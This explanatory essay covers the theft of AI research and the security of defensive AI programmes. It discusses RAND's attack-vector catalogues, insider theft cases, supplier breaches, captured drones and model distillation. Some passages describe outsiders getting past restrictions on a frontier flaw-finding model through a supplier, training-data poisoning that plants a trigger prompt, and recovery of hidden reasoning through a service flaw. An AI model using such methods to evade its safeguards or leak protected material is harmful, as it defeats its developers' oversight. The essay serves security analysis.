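# Theft of AI research and the security of defensive AI programmes

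## What a defensive AI programme holds that can be stolen

A defensive AI programme builds artificial intelligence that protects against attack. Some programmes are military and work on missile warning, air defence or the detection of hostile drones. Others are in computer security, where AI models search software for flaws so that its owners can fix them before an attacker finds them. Both kinds depend on research that a rival state, a criminal group or a competing company would want. Public evidence about the theft of such research comes mostly from commercial AI companies, because armed forces say little about their systems.

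### A missile-warning system and a flaw-finding model

American missile warning relies on infrared satellites that watch the earth and a ground system that turns their data into warnings. Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, describes the newest version of that ground system for Space Systems Command, the part of the US Space Force that develops and buys its equipment. FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) has a hardware and software framework, a data-processing system, command and control for the satellites, and ground stations. It already takes in data from two generations of satellites, the older of which first flew in the 1970s. The Space Force plans to add new constellations in low and medium orbits, and later ground radars. The old system could not process that much data. Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, also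 appear dimmer on radar and are hard to follow.

The claim that FORGE uses AI comes from SciTec, the contractor that supplies its data-processing applications; Sodders does not mention AI. SciTec describes "AI/ML throughout the stack" (ML is machine learning) and says the new processing detects stealthier threats sooner and tracks them longer. The Space Force is more direct about AI in its planned orbital interceptors. Space Systems Command's *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* states that missile defence, tracking and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". The Space Force expects to demonstrate a first capability in 2028 and, citing operational security, releases no further information.

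Project Glasswing is a civilian case and a much better documented one. Anthropic, an American AI company, announced it on 7 April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. The model is general-purpose, but it proved unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

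Anthropic held the model back from general release because it had not yet developed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers got similarly capable models. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). In October it began moving all members into a broader scheme for vetted security professionals.

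Glasswing is no longer the only programme of its type. OpenAI started Daybreak in May 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, which also reports the suspicion that Anthropic's caution was partly marketing. Most figures on Mythos Preview's capabilities come from Anthropic itself.

### How developers make a model

Modern AI systems are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic, arranged in layers, in which each layer multiplies its input by a set of numbers and passes the result to the next. Those numbers are the model weights. They start out more or less random, and training sets them. A computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (a quantity called the loss, L), and shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

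w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, explain that developers can specify the desired output either with examples, such as labelled images, or with a reward, such as winning a game. For a missile-warning model, an example might be a stretch of infrared recording labelled "launch" or "no launch". For a language model, it is a passage of text and the word that comes next.

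Training needs computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power has grown the most visibly. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the largest current models are trained with more than ten billion times as much computing as the largest models of 2010. The data are the examples the network learns from. The algorithms are the methods that determine the network's structure, how it learns, and how the developer cleans and orders the data.

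A newly trained model is seldom ready for use, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. They might train it to answer questions helpfully, for instance, or to refuse to write an attack. Trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, and others include filters, checks on users, monitoring and human approval. The refusals are in the model's weights, while the other safeguards surround the model as it runs on the developer's machines.

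### What a thief can take

The finished product is the file of model weights. Anyone with this file and suitable hardware can run the model without permission. They also have white-box access, which means they can study the model from the inside instead of only sending it questions. Developers keep the weights on the servers that train and serve the model, and can concentrate them in a few well-guarded places. Glasswing members do not need a copy because they reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own interface or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The file's size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes that store each one. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive but takes time to move unnoticed over a network. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download,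 although the methods behind them may still be secret.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for building or improving models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, is the fullest treatment of them as something to protect. It draws on a literature scan and the judgement of 20 experts. These insights include methods for designing and training a model, improving it afterwards, and running it faster or getting better answers out of it. They are found in code on developers' hard drives, design documents, chat and collaboration tools, slides for the leadership, and people's heads. They range in size from a tuning trick that may take a few sentences to explain to a complete training pipeline that may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

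Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's value and the amount of information needed to convey it, so a valuable insight isn't necessarily hard to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can even infer some insights from how a product behaves, though others leave no visible trace.

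Training data are usually the bulkiest asset. A hypothetical data set of ten trillion word fragments, at about four bytes each, would take up 40 terabytes, and sensor recordings can be far larger. The data are kept in the storage attached to the training computers and in whatever archive they came from. Much of the text in a commercial programme may be public, but a missile-warning archive is itself sensitive and may contain more than its owners have noticed. A Space Force colonel told Sodders that data sorted in the past may hold "remnants of other mission areas". FORGE will also process centrally the data that earlier systems kept apart, which helps analysts and would presumably help an intruder too.

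Source code and documents overlap with insights, since code often contains an insight written out in full. They also include material that isn't an insight, such as interface descriptions, test results, network diagrams and lists of who has access to what. They range from a single page to a large codebase, and are stored in code repositories and office systems that many employees use every day. Military programmes spread them across many firms. Space Systems Command, for example, signed twenty agreements with twelve companies for its interceptors alone.

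The findings of a flaw-finding programme are the most directly dangerous thing it has. On its public dashboard for 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, and knew of 629 repairs. More than 4,400 reported findings therefore had no known fix, not counting confirmed flaws that had yet to be reported. These figures also exclude the flaws that Glasswing members find in their own products. In the initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, the company and its partners put these at more than ten thousand of high or critical severity.

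These counts overstate what a thief would get, though by how much is hard to tell. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings straight to maintainers without an independent check. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. The article also cites Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. By either count, most of the listed findings remain unfixed. Even after a flaw is fixed, users remain exposed until they install the repair.

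According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each record contains the project, the location of the flaw, a description, technical details and the steps to reproduce the flaw. If each record were ten kilobytes of text, the whole list of candidates would take up less than 400 megabytes. Anthropic and the six security firms that check findings hold copies, and the maintainer has a copy of the record for each reported flaw. For each undisclosed finding, Anthropic's public ledger shows only a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can compute their hash and confirm that it matches the one published earlier.

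The last item is access to the running model. It is the smallest, just a password or a key of a few dozen characters, and it is spread across all the model's users. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview, each with its own staff, suppliers and machines.

### Theft, leaks, unauthorised use and distillation

Theft here means deliberately taking a copy without permission. Exfiltration is the technical step of moving the data out of the owner's systems. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for months.

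The same information can also leak by accident, when an employee says too much at a conference or over dinner, or sends a document to the wrong address. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat such leaks as a major risk for insights, and one that technical controls cannot handle on their own.

In unauthorised use, someone sends requests to a model without permission but does not take a copy of it. A small group of outsiders reportedly did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through the systems of an Anthropic supplier, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The developer can stop unauthorised use by cutting off the account, but it cannot do the same to someone who has stolen the weights.

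Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a security matter when an outsider does it against the developer's wishes. The outsider may be a paying customer and does not need to take any of the developer's files.

All of these are losses of secrecy. Tampering is a different harm, in which the intruder changes something instead of copying it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists data poisoning, the planting of corrupt examples in training data, alongside theft among the dangers that advanced systems attract. A rival who reaches the training data of a missile-warning model can copy it to learn which examples the model was trained on, or alter it, which might cause the model to overlook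 a particular missile. The same break-in can allow both theft and tampering, and a stolen copy is useful for planning the tampering.

How hard any of this is depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers of that class.

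### Why commercial developers count as part of defence

The same file of language model weights can write marketing copy and do defence work, so it is not clearly military in the way a missile-warning system is. Pruet and colleagues, who write for OpenAI, observe that general systems are replacing specialised AI functions, which makes military models harder to distinguish from commercial ones. They compare this with the marine chronometer, which its makers built for commercial navigation and which later changed naval war. OpenAI sells general models and so has an interest in this argument, but Mythos Preview fits it well, since Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning.

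Governments and alliances have begun to depend on such models too. Gekker and colleagues describe AI as rapidly entering national security functions. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June included suppliers whose code governments rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

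The companies behind these models therefore hold military assets without being military organisations. Their employees do not generally work under the rules of a weapons laboratory, and their business is to give customers access to the models. Gekker and colleagues point out that development is concentrated in a few private laboratories, which face state threats that no company can counter alone. The paper discloses that its lead author works for Irregular, which sells security testing to these laboratories.

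Whether the theft of such assets matters for defence depends on three questions. The first is whether it changes the balance between rivals. Theft might shorten the leading side's lead time, the number of months by which its capability is ahead of the other's, if the thief has the absorptive capacity (the hardware, data, skills and organisation) to turn stolen work into a working system. The second is whether theft weakens the defence itself, since an attacker who knows how a system detects missiles or which flaws remain unfixed can use that knowledge to plan an attack. The third is whether a model's safeguards are lost once a copy runs on somebody else's machines.

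## How AI research is taken: insiders, intrusions, suppliers and captured equipment

RAND has published two catalogues of ways an attacker could steal an AI developer's work. The first (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors for model weights, and the second (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) lists 44 for algorithmic insights. An attack vector is a single technique that brings the attacker closer to the target, and a real operation usually chains several.

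Both use the same nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using somebody else's login details, breaking access controls and bypassing them. A fifth covers techniques specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The others are human intelligence (bribes, extortion, placing a candidate in a job), unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access and attacks through suppliers.

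The later list has six more vectors than the earlier one but does not include all of the earlier ones. Password guessing and distillation appear only in the 2024 list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six vectors as their own contribution, and most of these exist because one person can tell an insight to another or leave it in view. They include drawing an employee out in conversation, approaching former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

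RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 catalogue, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies. It included an attack vector if it found evidence of successful use against real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought the technique was new but likely, or if several experts described cases for which there was no public evidence. A small part of the list therefore relies on accounts that outsiders cannot check.

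### Five classes of attacker

RAND's classes of operational capacity describe individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. The same intelligence service can run a cheap operation against one company and a very expensive one against another. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
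|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
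| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although a lone employee has far less money and often less skill. The budgets also leave out what a state has already built. An agency that already has a working way to break into a popular web browser spends little to use it again, so the cost of a single attack understates what the agency can do.

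The experts in the 2024 study rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed for each vector and class. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only commonly available protection. They judged eight of the 38 vectors to be probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

Repeated attempts change the picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

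1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, though they have many targets besides AI companies.

The 2026 study covered similar questions about insights. Ten of its 20 experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. They filled in worksheets beforehand, and the researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants rated human intelligence and other non-cyber risks, especially weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5. They judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised software from suppliers.

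This finding is less precise than it sounds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe collecting yes-or-no answers on each vector and converting the totals to a five-point scale, so a high score reflects how many experts thought an attack feasible more than how likely they thought it was. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human intelligence attacks, but only one specialised in supply chain attacks and one in AI research. The 2024 interviews support the finding on insiders, at least. The experts interviewed disagreed widely about exotic techniques, such as reading a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, but generally agreed that people inside the organisation were a serious risk.

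### Insiders: Linwei Ding and Chenguang Gong

The best-documented theft of AI research is a civilian case. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, helping graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train models, run machine-learning work efficiently. Google authorised him to see confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the models it supports.

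The indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), dates Ding's first upload to a personal cloud account to 21 May 2022. He continued until May 2023, copying the contents of the original files into new documents instead of moving the files themselves, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In June 2022 he was discussing a post as chief technology officer with Rongshu, a young Chinese company whose chief executive offered him about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

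The U.S. Department of Justice put the number of files at more than 500 in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a new indictment in February 2025. After the trial, it referred to more than two thousand pages of trade secrets. He took no model weights. The material described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on the chip maker Nvidia.

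Google had most of the expected controls. It monitored and logged certain data transfers, required two-factor login, and restricted sensitive information to staff who needed it for their work. It also compared where employees logged in with where their badges were scanned, and limited network access for staff travelling to China. Prosecutors had reason to describe these controls at length, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Even so, Ding spent five months in China from October 2022, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China.

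Google first noticed an employee's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he copied more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, but did not mention the earlier uploads. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

According to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip on 29 December about his activities in Beijing, where he had pitched Zhisuan to investors a month earlier. They locked his laptop, reviewed his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The evidence had been in Google's logs for up to 19 months. The FBI searched for further evidence on 6 January, the day before his flight.

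In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on fourteen counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. It cited his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. It also said he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

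On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven economic espionage counts and upheld the other seven. The dispute was about timing, because Ding took the files between May 2022 and April 2023 and most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from later in 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as writing that by then Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". In the judge's view, the trial evidence did not link the people Ding worked with in China to the state.

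On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that the sentence also included two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

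Chhabria gave two conflicting descriptions of Ding's theft less than two weeks apart. His ruling treated it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He later called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On either description, Ding needed no unusual technical skill. He had legitimate access, a year to use it and an employer that did not examine the relevant records until somebody outside gave it a reason to.

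Chenguang Gong's case involves defence research but not AI. He was an engineer at a research company in Malibu, California, that develops infrared sensors for space and military use. According to an affidavit filed by the U.S. Department of Justice, he started there in late January 2023, and contracts with the Defense Department and other government contractors funded much of the company's work.

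*California Man Headed to Prison for Stealing Missile Defense Secrets* (2025) reports that he moved more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices during his brief employment. They included blueprints for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches and track ballistic and hypersonic missiles, and others that would help American fighter aircraft detect and evade heat-seeking missiles. Investigators later found some of the files on devices in his temporary home in Thousand Oaks, according to Local News Matters.

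Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, pleaded guilty on 21 July 2025 to one count of stealing trade secrets. On 17 November a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He took about three times as many files as Ding and received a sentence nearly four times as long. However, file counts are a poor measure of damage, and the two men appeared before different judges.

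The case bears on missile-warning AI because infrared sensors produce the data that a system like FORGE turns into warnings. A rival with the sensors' blueprints could learn something about what the software has to work with. A defensive AI programme can thus lose important information through a hardware contractor that has never trained a model. Both men were convicted of theft of trade secrets, so neither conviction depends on proof that a foreign government received anything.

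### Intrusions from outside

An outsider has to obtain the access that Ding and Gong already had. The intruder generally gets into a device or account first, perhaps by deceiving an employee or exploiting an unpatched software flaw, then uses it to reach more valuable systems, and finally copies the data out. If the data is terabytes of weights, copying it out is the step most likely to attract attention. Stealing a design document or a few hundred lines of code is much easier.

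Well-funded organisations have failed to prevent severe breaches. RAND's list of victims includes several American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, American nuclear power plants, and two companies that now develop frontier models, Google and Microsoft. According to a 2010 press report that RAND cites, the intruders who broke into Google could alter source code, which would have allowed tampering as well as theft. Microsoft confirmed in March 2022 that the criminal hacking group Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code through what the company described as limited access. Neither breach was a theft of model weights, but source code is one of the places where companies keep algorithmic insights.

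States work on a larger scale. RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the then FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Estimates for North Korea run from $400 million to $800 million a year. These figures measure effort across every kind of target, so they do not show how often anyone tried to steal AI research, and some come from governments with an interest in making an adversary look formidable. They still strongly suggest that states have the means to steal it.

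The most capable attackers also use zero-days, flaws that nobody else has found and that the software's maker has therefore had zero days to fix. RAND's experts disagreed most about two of the techniques associated with such attackers: side-channel attacks (reading signals that equipment gives off unintentionally) and access to large numbers of zero-days. Fewer people have direct experience of these two than of the other techniques, and those who do often cannot discuss it. Models that find flaws cheaply, as Mythos Preview does, may give zero-days to attackers who could not have afforded them when RAND collected its estimates. Defenders can use the same models to fix the flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain.

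Some intrusions could go through the developer's own AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees material from projects they have no right to see. An attacker could also plant examples in the training data so that the finished model reveals information when given a certain prompt. Security staff at frontier companies described both as growing concerns. These remain possibilities rather than documented losses, and most experts in the 2024 interviews had agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

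### Suppliers

A developer with a well-protected network can still lose information through a company it works with. RAND's 2026 catalogue distinguishes between the services and equipment an organisation uses, vendors that hold its information, outside code built into its software, and front companies set up by an attacker. The experts rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible for all five classes of attacker, because most AI development depends on open-source code that almost anyone can contribute to. They considered tampering with hardware much harder for OC1 and OC2, since it requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

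The breach of Mercor combined two of these weaknesses. Mercor recruits specialists who write and grade training examples for AI developers. The attackers reached it through LiteLLM, an open-source library for using models from many companies through a single interface. A developer that hires such a firm therefore depends on the security of the firm and of every library the firm has installed, most of which the developer has never examined.

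A data supplier knows which tasks a customer pays experts to demonstrate, how graders score answers and which abilities the customer wants to improve next, even though it may have no weights or training code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count strategies for selecting and preparing data among the algorithmic insights worth protecting. A supplier that serves several competing developers would hold parts of all their plans.

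The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which Anthropic investigated, also went through a supplier. If the reports are right, a small group of outsiders got past Anthropic's restrictions on the model within weeks of its announcement, through a route that the list of approved partners did not cover.

Military programmes also have long supply chains. The twelve companies with agreements for the Space Force's planned interceptors each have subcontractors, and Gong's employer was one of the many research firms that depend on such work. A government can inspect a prime contractor's network, but it will know much less about the software libraries on a small subcontractor's computers.

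### Captured equipment

Commercial frontier models run in data centres, and users reach them over a network. A defensive system in the field may not have a network connection. An interceptor drone that has to recognise its target while an enemy jams its radio cannot reach a remote server, so it carries the model on board. If the drone comes down intact in enemy-held territory, the enemy physically holds the model's weights.

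RAND's 2024 feasibility scores assume that a frontier model fills terabytes and that its owner must keep it available online. RAND expects its findings to hold for other models with these properties, but a drone's model has neither, so the scores do not apply to it. A hypothetical image-recognition model with 50 million weights at one byte each would take up 50 megabytes, one forty-thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte language model, and a thief would not need to move it slowly over a monitored network.

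Several of RAND's physical vectors apply once equipment has been captured, including direct access to the system, removal of its storage and defeat of the security built into its hardware. RAND's "military takeover" is unlikely for an office in California, but in a war it is close to how equipment normally changes hands. The OC classes measure money, people and time, so they give little indication of how hard it is for a soldier to pick up wrecked equipment.

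A captor who can read the storage could recover the weights, the software around them and settings such as the confidence level at which the system reports a target. The storage might also hold recordings from earlier flights and the keys for encrypted radio links. RAND notes that an attacker may be able to infer the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) from the structure of the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can expose some of the techniques used to create or improve the model. The training data, the training code and the record of what the developer tried and abandoned would normally not be on the captured equipment.

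Someone who captures the wreck may still struggle to extract the model. The crash may have destroyed the memory. The owner may have encrypted the storage or fitted anti-tamper parts that erase the key when someone opens the case. The file may also be in a format made for one particular chip, so the captor has to work out the format or reuse the chip. These obstacles delay the captor, which may be enough to protect the developer if it replaces the model every few weeks.

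Owners usually notice a loss through capture sooner than a loss through the other routes. A unit that launches a drone generally knows when it fails to return, whereas Google did not know for more than a year that it had lost anything. But the unit can't tell whether the enemy found the drone, whether its storage survived or whether anyone managed to read it, so the prudent course is to assume all three. If hundreds of identical drones carry the same weights, losing one then means treating the weights on all of them as exposed.

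This route matters much less for missile warning. FORGE processes its satellites' data on the ground, behind fences and guards, so a thief who wanted its software would more plausibly use an insider, break into a network or go through a contractor.

### The public record on stolen weights

None of the thefts described so far involved the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

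RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. These incidents show that developers can permanently lose control of their weights, but not whether a rival could take a closely guarded model and keep the theft secret.

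The value of the missing evidence depends on how often a theft would become public. Suppose that there have been n thefts and that each comes to light with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that the public has heard of none is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming known, five thefts would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time, so hearing of none would be good evidence that they had not happened. If the chance were 10%, all five would stay hidden 59% of the time, and hearing of none would be very weak evidence. Nobody knows the true chance, and it surely differs between thieves.

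There are good reasons to think that only a small share of thefts by states become public. The victim may never notice the copying. A company that does notice may keep quiet because of its customers, its investors or a possible lawsuit, and a government that detects the theft may not want to reveal how. The thief also has reason to keep quiet, to preserve its access and avoid retaliation. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by the most persistent groups last for years before discovery. These claims come from people who work in security and cannot show their evidence, but they concern the operations that would be hardest to see.

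Even thefts that become public take time to surface. Ding was indicted more than 21 months after his first upload, and it would have taken longer without the tip. A theft of weights that began in spring 2024 and took as long to surface would still have been secret in December 2025. Today's most important models are newer than spring 2024, so a theft of their weights could still be secret.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Ding and Gong both worked in California, kept evidence in accounts or devices that American investigators could search, and were within reach of an American court. None of this applies to an intelligence officer who never leaves home. Insiders therefore probably make up a larger share of known thefts than of all thefts. Neither the court record nor the invisibility of state intrusions shows how common those intrusions are.

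The lack of public reports is some evidence that model weights have not been stolen, because some thieves would reveal the theft. A criminal group that wanted a ransom would threaten to publish the weights, and an activist would publish them. The absence of such incidents makes it unlikely that thefts of this kind have happened, at least for the leading closed models. Owners also have a better chance of noticing the theft of weights than the theft of an idea, because weights are large and stored in relatively few places. The public record gives almost no indication of how often algorithmic insights are stolen, because an employee can memorise one and leave without taking a file.

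Better data would have to come from the developers. On 30 September 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna wrote to AI companies asking for figures on attempts to steal from them. Attempts are in one respect more informative than confirmed thefts, because there should be many more of them and a company can admit to a failed attack with less embarrassment. But a company can count only the attempts it detects, so one that reports very few may be rarely attacked or may have poor monitoring. Before the tip about Ding, Google would have had nothing to report about his first year of uploads.

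## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities using only the model's answers. The public evidence of distillation comes from civilian AI, because commercial developers sell their models' answers to customers.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to avoid the cost of running very large models, or groups of models whose predictions are averaged, for many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher.

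An ordinary training example for an image classifier gives only the correct label, while the teacher's output gives a probability for every label. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Training on these probabilities gives the student information about which things resemble each other.

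A good teacher is usually so confident that the informative probabilities are tiny. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten them with a setting called the temperature, T. The network computes a raw score z for each label i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a teacher model scores a handwritten 2 as 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". If we ignore the other digits, the probabilities at the normal temperature of 1 are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At a temperature of 5 they are 68%, 21% and 11%, so the resemblance between this 2 and a 3 has a real effect on the student's training.

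Training then reduces a loss with two parts:

L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, q₁ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and y is the correct label. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The first term therefore trains the student to match the teacher, and the second trains it to give the correct answer. α sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

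On a standard set of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 test errors and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the teacher's outputs, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

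### Training on written answers

A language model also computes probabilities, one for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. A commercial service normally sends the customer only the text, so the customer sees which token the model chose but not how close the others came. A distiller therefore treats the written answer as a correct example and reduces

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

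where x is the question, yₜ is the answer's token number t, and q is the probability that the student gives to that token. This is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning a language model, with the teacher's text in place of a human's. Each token carries less information than the full set of probabilities would, but the distiller can ask more questions and choose them to suit the skill it wants.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, also distinguishes the 2015 method from today's distillation, which she describes as mostly a way of generating training data. She leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and used to be on OpenAI's board.

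In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example of this kind of copying. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, reported in the Straits Times article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

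*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes three ways to distil a teacher model besides copying its written answers. The distiller can extract the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, have the teacher remove errors and duplicates from existing data, or use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts at a problem. In the third method, training reinforces the attempts that score well. The student copies no answers, so a search of its training data for the teacher's text would miss the teacher's contribution.

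The reasoning is especially valuable, so many American developers hide it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested its value by training student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. OpenAI has an interest in this result, because it justifies withholding something that customers pay for. O'Shei objects that customers need the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong. In October 2026, researchers reported that they had recovered hidden reasoning through a weakness in OpenAI's service that had since been fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

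### What a distilled model lacks

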